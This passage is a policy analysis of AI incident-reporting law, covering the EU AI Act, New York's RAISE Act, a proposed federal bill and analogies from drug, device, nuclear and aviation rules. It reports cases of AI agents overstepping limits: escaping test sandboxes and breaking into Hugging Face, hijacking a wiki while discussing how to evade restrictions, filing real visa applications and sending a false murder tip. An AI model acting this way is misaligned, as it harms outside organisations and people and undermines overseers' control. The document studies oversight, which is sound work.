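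This is far more than the short statement California requires, and it resembles the phased duty Wei and Heim suggested. But the form doesn't suit a harmless event well. The company would have little to enter under harm and victims, and the explanation of why the model acted as it did, which would matter most, could arrive weeks after the first notice.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little more willing to report doubtful cases, but it does not promise them immunity from fines.

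### What OpenAI told the European authorities

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's September 18 article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Neither the report nor its date seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline or what it disclosed about the earlier warnings in May and June.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a filing but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not file one. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident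 the report concerned. A filing would not prove that OpenAI had to report the case, because a company may report an event out of caution, and The Next Web could not establish which obligation the filing was meant to satisfy.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. The AI Office already knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

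Euractiv says in its headline that OpenAI failed to report the incident in line with EU rules, but acknowledges in the article that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If the attempt failed and did no damage, it was at most a near miss, and Commitment 9 would not have required a report. Euractiv's more cautious suggestion, that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, fits the evidence better, and the wording allows that reading.

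### Other EU laws

Some older European laws can require a report before any harm occurs. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers essential services and other important organizations, an incident is significant if it has caused or is "capable of causing" severe operational disruption. The organization must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Data protection law also applies to an intrusion by an AI agent. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether or not a human attacker was involved.

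These duties fall mainly on the organization that the agent entered. It can describe the damage to its systems but may not know that an AI agent caused it, let alone whose. Hugging Face could not name the attacker when it reported its breach to the police. A developer's report would identify the agent and its developer, so the gaps in the AI Act still matter where these laws apply.

### Models that a company has not released

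All of this applies only if the Act covers the model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and nearly all the confirmed cases of 2026 happened in tests.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty because Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, while the model that OpenAI held chiefly responsible was unreleased and the test was internal. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* weakens this argument by noting that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that the breach was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

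The dispute would be harder to settle if it had involved only an unreleased model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models a company never releases. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this limit applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but its developer never chose to test it there. A benchmark that deliberately gives agents access to live websites looks more like real-world testing than a sealed sandbox does.

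The code's commitment to track incidents over a model's whole lifecycle suggests that incidents during testing are included. But the code is a means of complying with the Act, and a company could argue that the code cannot create a duty where the Act does not apply.

### What happens after a report

The developer investigates its own incident and writes the root cause analysis, which the AI Office receives in confidence. The European rules don't require an independent investigation after a report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, criticizes the rules for this and for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

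Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, gain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. None of these powers depends on a serious incident report, so the AI Office could use them to examine behavior that harmed nobody.

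The European Union's rules have begun to catch uninstructed behavior that harms nobody. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

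The Commission could ask about the break-ins because they were already public. If an agent escaped its sandbox during a test but did nothing serious, and its developer did not disclose the escape, the AI Office would have no particular reason to ask about it.

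## What would a law that requires no harm look like, and should tests count?

To require reports of behavior that harms nobody, lawmakers have to describe that behavior precisely enough for a company to recognize it. New York's legislature passed a bill with such a description in June 2025, and a member of the US Congress proposed a broader one a year later. The White House and the Australian government also want such reports but have not yet defined what companies should report. Nearly all the confirmed cases of 2026 happened in tests or training, so the effect of any such law will depend largely on whether it covers behavior in those settings.

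### New York's first version

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was bill S6953B. It would have made large developers report every "safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or one of four events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

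- autonomous behavior by a frontier model "other than at the request of a user";
- the theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

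The clause on autonomous behavior comes close to simply describing an uninstructed action. On its own, it would cover an agent that corrects a spelling mistake nobody mentioned, so the condition about increased risk had to exclude nearly everything the clause covered. An attacker who plants hidden text is not a user, so the clause might also have covered prompt injections, which the federal guidance on control incidents leaves out. But a developer could have replied that an agent following an attacker's orders is not acting "autonomously".

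The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to, which would be a crime if a person did it, and they did so with little human involvement. The bill covered critical harm caused by this kind of conduct. Unlike California's deception category, the clause did not require the model to deceive anyone, so Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases could have qualified too. But the bill had the same weakness as California's law, because it set no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The visa applications would have met the clause on autonomous behavior but probably not the condition about risk, since an incomplete form is weak evidence about the chance of a hundred deaths.

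The bill passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes known as chapter amendments. The final law replaces the "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident."

The most likely reason is that New York wanted its law to match California's. The state replaced the whole definition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, California's figure. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the final law also lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, as California's does. None of this suggests that anyone objected to the clause on autonomous behavior in particular, so it may have disappeared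 along with the rest of the old definition.

### The Moran bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a much broader federal duty. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the bill, whose text is dated June 23, 2026. It has not become law. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents break out of a test.

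The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have to report any of the following:

- **Clause A:** behavior "expressing that the model is attempting" to escape human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, avoid being shut down or modified, gain access or privileges without authorization, or weaken human control in some other way.
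- **Clause B:** theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or behavior suggesting that a model is trying to copy its own weights out.
- **Clauses C and E:** capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- **Clause D:** evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety.
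- **Clause F:** certain near misses.
- **Clause G:** anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation.

Clause A matters most for uninstructed behavior because it covers attempts even if they fail and do no damage. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and a firewall stops it, the event would probably count as a near-miss under the federal guidance, but clause A would treat it like a successful escape. Clause A also sets no minimum severity, while clauses C, D and E refer to serious risks or implications. One of Anthropic's models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit, and a cautious lawyer might advise reporting even that as an attempt to circumvent a safeguard. Under the bill, the Secretary is to avoid "undue reporting burden", but it is unclear whether regulations could add a severity threshold to the clause.

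Clause A could still miss some of the stranger cases. The agents that filed visa applications used a public form and gained no special access. The agent that sent a false murder tip deceived the police, who were neither its evaluators nor its operators. Both actions were uninstructed, but clause A depends on whether the model was working against the people who control it, not on who directed the behavior. It would therefore cover an agent that tried to disable a safeguard because of a prompt injection.

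### What proves that a model is attempting something

Attempting something normally means aiming at it, and researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model is aiming at. If clause A required proof that the model had a goal of escaping control, a developer could dispute almost every case.

The word "expressing" suggests a different reading, in which the evidence is a statement, such as a model writing in its reasoning that it will hide a file from its evaluators. Such statements are easy to search for, but a rule that depended on them would cover a model that wrote this and did nothing, and would miss one that hid the file without saying so. The agents on the German wiki fit this reading unusually well because they wrote thousands of messages to one another, and some discussed how to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

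It would be more practical to judge the attempt by the model's actions. On this reading, a model attempts to circumvent a safeguard if it takes steps that would get past the safeguard if they succeeded, regardless of how the model describes those steps in its reasoning.

The outcome of Anthropic's four cases would depend on which reading applies. The models plainly tried to get into computer systems, but their reasoning often described those systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic could have argued in July that the models attempted access but not *unauthorized* access. That argument fails if attempts are judged by an outside observer's description, because the systems' owners had not given permission.

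Unauthorized access is one of the easier behaviors in clause A to establish, because investigators can compare an agent's commands with its permissions. Resistance to shutdown is harder to establish, because an agent that keeps working after an order to stop may not have processed the order. Deception is harder still, because a false statement can be an ordinary mistake.

Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, requires proof of intentional access, and that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. New York's legislature tried to avoid this problem with a bill that tests whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human". But an earlier Senate version counted only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so someone would still have had to imagine a state of mind for the model.

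The Moran bill reduces the problem by requiring a report, even without proof, when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the behavior has occurred. Under a literal reading, though, the duty might never begin if staff saw the evidence but drew no conclusion. New York's first version was stricter because it started the 72 hours when the developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so a company that had read the logs could not escape the duty by declining to interpret them. Congress could borrow that phrase and replace "expressing that the model is attempting" with a description of what the model did and what would have happened if nothing had stopped it.

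### Near misses that luck prevented

Clause F applies when one of the other events was "reasonably likely to occur" and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such causes include a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent. If the developer's monitoring stopped the event, clause F does not apply. The AI Incident Database makes a similar distinction for near harms.

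This makes sense for clauses about theft and weapons. If thieves nearly obtained a model's weights and failed because their own server crashed, the developer's security did not work, and other developers may have the same weakness. Clause F adds little for an agent's behavior, because clause A already covers failed attempts, whatever stopped them. It would mainly be useful for dangerous conditions that no agent exploited. Anthropic, for example, would have had to decide, for any test run in which the model never used the open internet connection, whether an intrusion had been reasonably likely and whether it would have been serious enough.

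The word "only" also gives developers a way to avoid reporting. Suppose an agent attacks a hospital and fails partly because the hospital had just updated its software and partly because the developer had limited the agent's running time. The time limit is a safeguard that contributed to the failure, so the near-miss clause may not apply. A developer might also argue that a model's own decision to stop results from safety training and so counts as one of the developer's mitigations. This argument could arise in a case like that of the Anthropic research model that stopped partway through a break-in, although clause A would probably require a report there anyway.

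### Deadlines, protection and penalties

Under the Moran bill, a developer would have to report within seven days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and add important information as it emerged. On May 26, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet against the rules. If the bill had been in force and covered those models, OpenAI would have had to report by June 2, more than five weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

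In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. The same protection would cover material the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, and the public could not obtain it through a records request.

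These limits have three exceptions. Agencies could use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A court could hold the developer liable for the underlying incident if the evidence came from somewhere else. California's attorney general could therefore investigate a breach like Hugging Face's, but would have to build the case without the federal report.

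Hoefer points out that a candid report, which explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent a repeat. These limits are meant to keep reports candid, but the bill leaves the people affected at some disadvantage. It would not require the developer or the government to warn an organization whose systems an agent had entered, and if the organization later sued, it could not obtain the report.

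The penalties for failing to report are larger than California's. The Secretary could impose up to $2 million for a violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a report ten days late could bring fines of up to $20 million. The Secretary could also subpoena records and inspect a company's files, powers that matter more than the fines if the company never admits that anything happened.

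### The White House's demand

In October 2026, the Trump administration asked for faster reports but gave companies much less guidance. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), does not define an incident or cite a law that creates the duty. It warns that the government will not tolerate late notice but names no penalty.

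The statement refers instead to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. This seems to be the accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding", as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The administration evidently thinks tests count, since the events that prompted its demand all came from Anthropic's tests and the visa applications had not compromised any government system.

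On October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It also adopted its charter that day. Gold (2026) explains in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends around February 12, 2027. According to Stan, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

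The administration has other ways to apply pressure. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. But the task force appears to have become more accommodating in November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, says the task force advised federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Michael was still working on reporting procedures with the companies then. If the post is accurate, the administration was offering incentives for voluntary reporting about five weeks after calling reports "not optional".

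### Australia's plan

Australia's government began work on a reporting duty after a June 2026 breach in which one of OpenAI's agents got into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

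In September, the Australian government said that new AI laws would start in 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the laws might require companies to report security breaches by their products. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident.

The recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, instead presents mandatory reporting as a decision. The government has announced a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).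 It has therefore committed to stronger oversight, but it could still choose a narrow reporting duty.

The recommendation goes beyond the security breaches that the government discussed in September. It also covers "misaligned behaviour", which does not have to harm anyone and might include the visa applications and the false murder tip. The term would need a careful definition, since Anthropic changed its mind within two months about whether its own models had been misaligned.

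### How the rules treat behavior in tests

Developers often try to provoke bad behavior to study it. A tester may leave a password where an agent will find it, or tell an agent that someone is about to shut it down, and then watch what it does. California's SB 53 and the Moran bill exempt some of this work. New York's first version did not, and the federal guidance has no separate exemption in its definition.

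| Text | Exemption for tests | A simulated exercise meant to provoke deception | A hacking test that reaches a real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, deception category | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Exempt | Covered only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Moran bill, clause A | Behavior that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, under further conditions | Exempt, unless it indicates similar behavior in deployment | Disputed |
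| Federal guidance (voluntary) | None | Covered if uninstructed and significant | Covered if significant |
| New York's first version | None | Covered only with evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Probably covered |

In the federal guidance, the word "uninstructed" exempts some tests. If a tester orders an agent to break out of its sandbox, the operator has directed the action, so it is not a control incident. But a breakout could count as one if the tester only gave the agent the opportunity, because the action was then uninstructed.

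The Moran bill's longer exemption covers behavior "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", with two further conditions. The model must not be in "production deployment", and its conduct in the test must not be "indicative of analogous behavior" when deployed. The exemption covers only evaluations, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke OpenAI's rules during training in May.

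Clause B deals with tests separately and less clearly. It mentions behavior suggesting that a model is trying to copy its weights "or otherwise facilitate unauthorized transfer" of them "outside of a testing environment". The last phrase could refer to where the attempt happens, in which case attempts during a test do not count. It could also refer to where the weights would go, in which case a model that tried to copy itself out of a test sandbox would be reportable.

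### How an exemption for probing could cover a real break-in

SB 53's exemption applies only to deception, so it probably would not cover a hacking test like ExploitGym, the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

Clause A of the Moran bill lists more behaviors, and its exemption is correspondingly wider. The list includes attempting to gain unauthorized access to systems, which hacking tests are designed to elicit. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied because the agents' task in ExploitGym was to break into computers, and they did so. Anthropic could have argued the same about its capture-the-flag exercises. The clause would then exclude the events that had made a broader trigger seem necessary.

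The exemption's conditions provide some answers to this argument, but each leaves room for dispute:

- **"Such behavior"** could mean hacking in general, or only the attacks on practice targets that the test set up. The narrower meaning would make the attack on Hugging Face reportable.
- **"Solely"** might exclude behavior that also depended on something outside the test's design, such as a software flaw that opened a route to the internet. A developer could reply that the agents used the flaw only because they wanted the test's answers.
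- **"Production deployment"** is difficult because two kinds of model took part in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public at the time, while OpenAI never meant to release the research model. If the phrase refers to the model, the exemption could fail for one and apply to the other, although both took part in the same attack. If it refers to the particular copy under test, neither was in production.
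- **"Indicative of analogous behavior"** requires a prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked most of what happened, which supports an exemption. But developers run tests largely to learn how a model may behave later. The more realistic the test, the weaker the claim that its results indicate nothing about deployment.

The developer would have to settle these points within seven days and would be the first to decide whether the exemption applied. If it wrongly decided, in good faith, that the exemption did apply, the government might never hear of the event.

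The wiki case would be easier to decide, because OpenAI's agents were doing a web research benchmark that nobody designed to elicit evasion, so the exemption would not protect the company. A developer that lost control of a test for dangerous behavior could therefore have a better excuse for not reporting it than one whose agents misbehaved during routine work. That is hard to justify, because losing control of a test for dangerous behavior is more likely to cause serious damage.

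### What developers would lose without any exemption

Without an exemption for tests, every successful attempt to provoke bad behavior could create a duty to report. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80% of runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise, so a thousand runs could create about 800 reportable events. Investigating a real incident could add many more if the developer reruns parts of it to find the cause, as Anthropic did in the Mythos 5 case.

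The larger loss would come from weaker testing. A developer that looks hard for bad behavior would have more to report than one that barely looks, so it could appear more dangerous. It might respond by making its tests less demanding, running fewer of them or refusing outside researchers access to its models. The Moran bill's limits on the use of reports would reduce the legal risk, but not the work of reporting or the risk that a leaked total would embarrass the company.

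These drawbacks are a stronger argument against requiring a separate report for each run than for keeping all test results from the government. Clauses C and E of the Moran bill already require developers to report dangerous capabilities, with no exemption for those found in tests, which is how developers discover most of them. If a test showed that a model could attack a power grid, the developer would have to report it, but if the same test showed that the model tended to attack targets nobody had chosen, the developer might not have to. A periodic summary of deliberately provoked behavior would give the government both kinds of information without hundreds of individual reports.

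A better exemption could cover behavior that a developer deliberately provokes, as long as it affects only the systems and people included in the test. The exemption would end once the agent acted on anything else, whatever the test was designed to elicit. A developer can usually tell from its logs whether this happened, without predicting how the model would behave in deployment.

This line would make the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four cases reportable under clause A, while the simulated exercises would stay exempt. It would also cover the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which the agents had permission to use the internet but the people and organizations they acted against had not agreed to take part. Because the institute does not develop the models, the Moran bill would require Anthropic and OpenAI to report the test, and only once they learned what their models had done.

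OpenAI's internal software service is a harder case. The agents took it over during a test, but OpenAI owned the service and used it to supply them with software, so the company could argue that it was part of the test. An exemption for tests would need to cover only the intended use of the systems a test provides. Agents could then download software from the service without creating a duty to report, but the exemption would end if they took administrator control of it. The agents did this several days before any of them reached Hugging Face.

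## How do drug trials, medical devices, nuclear power and aviation define the unexpected?

Regulators in other industries have worked for decades on how to describe an event in advance when nobody knows what form it will take, which is the problem the Moran bill is meant to solve. US federal rules take four approaches. A drug company compares a patient's reaction with a document it wrote beforehand. A device maker considers what would happen if a malfunction occurred again. A nuclear plant's owner reports a condition that its safety analysis did not cover, and an aircraft's operator checks the event against a list.

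Anthropic's visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, are a good test of these approaches because they did almost no damage and nobody had planned for them. They were for non-immigrant visas and were submitted through a public form (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic told the State Department about them on October 8.

### Departure from a written baseline

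A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States works under an investigational new drug application (IND). It writes an investigator brochure that tells the doctors running the trial what it knows about the drug, including the harm it can do. *IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a reaction as "unexpected" if the brochure does not list it, or does not list it "at the specificity or severity that has been observed".

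The rule gives examples. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If the brochure lists only strokes in general, a stroke caused by a traveling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific.

The brochure must also list the reaction as one that occurs with this particular drug. It isn't enough to warn that related drugs cause it or that the drug's pharmacology makes it plausible. An older version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), defined an unexpected reaction more directly as one that "has not been previously observed", whether or not anyone could have anticipated it. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from avoiding the duty to report by listing many predictions, because the first serious case of a predicted behavior would still be unexpected.

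An unexpected reaction is reportable only if it is also serious and there is evidence that the drug caused it. Serious reactions include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects, along with some events that may need treatment to prevent one of these. A single case can be evidence of causation if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some severe skin reactions are. If patients often have the event anyway, there is evidence of causation only when it occurs more often in the treated group than in a control group.

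The sponsor must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and every participating investigator within 15 calendar days of determining that the reaction qualifies. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the event.

The rule also covers some events that are expected or that harm no patient. A sponsor must report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction, even if the brochure already lists that reaction. It must also report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people. A simulation in which an AI model behaves badly resembles those laboratory tests, and a developer could likewise report the findings without filing a report for each run.

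Drug tr​rules also offer a better model for exempting tests than the Moran bill does. If a trial measures deaths, the sponsor ordinarily reports them as its protocol describes. But it must report a death separately if the death is unexpected and evidence suggests the drug caused it, as with a fatal allergic reaction. By analogy, OpenAI could have recorded its agents' attacks on practice targets as ordinary test results, but it would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face separately.

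The drug rule as written would not cover the visa applications, because nobody's health suffered. If an AI law borrowed the baseline without the medical definition of seriousness, the May application would have been reportable unless Anthropic had already recorded this behavior in the same model. If Anthropic had then added the behavior to the baseline, the 19 applications in August would have counted as expected. The increase might still have been reportable, depending on how many test runs Anthropic did in each period.

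### The recurrence test

A medical device maker may have to report a malfunction that injured nobody. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires manufacturers to report within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies when the information reasonably suggests that the device malfunctioned and that a repeat, in that device or a similar one, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

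Suppose a pump for intravenous drugs runs at ten times its set speed while a nurse is checking it, with no patient attached. The manufacturer would have to report the fault because a patient could be attached next time. Under the drug rule, by contrast, a reaction is not life-threatening merely because a more severe form of it might have killed the patient.

The recurrence test is useful for AI because an event can be reportable even if, by luck, it caused no harm. But the test depends on a prediction, and "likely" can mean different things. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance that a repeat would cause death or serious injury is "not remote", which is a much lower bar than "likely" in ordinary speech. A legislature that copied the test would need to specify which threshold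 it meant.

It would also need to specify how broadly to describe the malfunction. If the malfunction is described as "the agent files an incomplete visa application", a repeat would waste a little of an official's time. Anthropic groups such cases under a broader description, in which Claude submits "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The false homicide tip also fits that description, and a repeat could send detectives after an innocent person. If the malfunction is described as an agent using a live website when its practice site fails to load, a repeat could involve a hospital's or bank's website.

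The most useful description identifies the decision the agent got wrong and leaves out details that could easily change. For the visa applications, the agent wrongly decided to treat a live site as a substitute for a practice one.

On that description, the applications would be reportable only if the law also counted harms such as a false arrest or the corruption of official records, and only if a harmful repeat was likely. The number of applications would not change this. The device rules provide for trend analysis, but according to a copy of the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, it is used to show that reportable events need remedial action, so twenty events that are each too minor to report would not become reportable together.

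### A state outside prior analysis

Before a company can run a nuclear reactor, it has to analyze how the plant would cope with a range of failures. An "unanalyzed condition" is one that analysis did not cover. Suppose engineers discover that a burst pipe in one room would flood the pumps meant to respond to it. No pipe has burst, but the company can no longer rely on an analysis in which the pumps kept working.

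The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the company to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if such a condition "significantly degrades plant safety". The same deadline applies to a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, such as shutting down the reactor. The failure of one component does not count if a working backup in the same system was available.

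More urgent events have shorter deadlines. The company must report a declared emergency within an hour, and a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require within four hours. It also has four hours to report an event related to health, safety or the environment if it plans a news release or notifies another government agency. A similar clause for AI would at least ensure that the responsible regulator did not learn of an incident from the press.

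For many of these events, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. The report must cover how staff discovered each failure, its cause "if known", earlier similar events at the plant and plans to prevent more. While the event is still going on, the company must pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An unknown cause therefore adds to what the company must tell the NRC, but the first notice is due whether or not the cause is known. This supports treating explanation as a second step in AI incident reporting too.

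The rule includes the words "significantly degrades" because an older requirement sometimes produced reports of little safety significance. That requirement, which NRC staff recommended dropping, was to report whenever a plant was outside its "design basis", the set of conditions its design had to withstand. The Federal Register (2000) describes another proposed trigger, for a badly degraded component whose problem could affect similar components. Some commenters opposed it, and the current rule does not include it. The current wording has also needed explanation, and the NRC has published a supplement to its guidance on what counts as a degraded or unanalyzed condition.

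Anthropic presumably planned its visa test on the assumption that the practice sites would load. When the sites failed to load, the agents had a form to file and access to the live internet. A rule on unanalyzed conditions could have required a report of that setup before any agent filed anything, if someone had noticed the problem and judged it significant.

This approach emphasizes the test environment, which fits one reading of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. But Anthropic also found that its models had been reckless, and a report about the environment alone would omit that finding.

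AI law could adapt an exemption in the nuclear rules. The activation of certain safety systems need not be reported if it belongs to a "pre-planned sequence" in a test or in the running of the reactor. The visa applications would not qualify, because the plan was for agents to use practice sites, and the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify either. The nuclear wording is easier to apply than an exemption for behavior a test was "designed to elicit", because an investigator can compare what happened with a plan that existed before the test.

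The main obstacle is that an AI developer may have no comparable analysis, in which case every condition would be unanalyzed. A parallel rule for nuclear plants in the Code of Federal Regulations avoids ambiguity by tying the trigger to one specific analysis, with the words "not analyzed under § 53.450". An AI law could require a written plan for each test with internet access that states which systems the agents may reach and what should happen if part of the environment fails. Any significant departure from the plan would then be reportable.

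### A fixed list

Aviation relies less on predictions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, after an accident or any serious incident on a list. The list includes:

- a malfunction or failure of the flight control system;
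- a fire in flight;
- a crew member's inability to perform normal duties because of injury or illness;
- the complete loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays;
- an airline's landing or takeoff on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

None of these entries requires an injury. If an airliner lands on an empty taxiway and stops safely, the operator must report it, whatever the pilot's reason. The operator does not have to decide whether the landing was serious, because the NTSB made that decision when it wrote the list. Some entries require judgment. For example, a collision warning must be reported only if following it was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.

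The regulation defines an "incident" much more broadly, as any occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". It does not require operators to notify the NTSB of incidents that are not on the list, but aviation workers can describe them in confidential reports to NASA.

The first notice contains basic facts, including the nature of the event "so far as is known". The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but has to file one for a listed incident only if the NTSB requests it. In both cases the operator must preserve its records, including flight recordings. An AI law could impose the same duty for an agent's transcripts and logs, so that investigators could later check the developer's first explanation.

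A list can only cover events its drafters thought of. The NTSB amended its list four times between 1995 and 2015. Someone writing a list for AI agents at the start of 2026 would probably have included break-ins and stolen model weights, but not visa applications.

An entry modeled on the taxiway one could avoid this problem, because the taxiway entry describes where the aircraft went, not what happened as a result. A comparable entry for AI might cover an agent that submits a form, posts a message or makes a change on a live system outside its assigned task. It would have covered all 20 visa applications, the homicide tip and the messages on the German wiki. It would miss an agent that only read private files, so unauthorized access would need its own entry.

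| Approach | Deadline in the original rule | Visa applications under the original rule | Visa applications if an AI law borrowed the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written baseline (drug trials) | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | No report | Report in May unless already listed; August depends on the baseline and the rate |
| Recurrence test (medical devices) | 30 days | No report | Depends on how broadly the law describes the malfunction and the harm |
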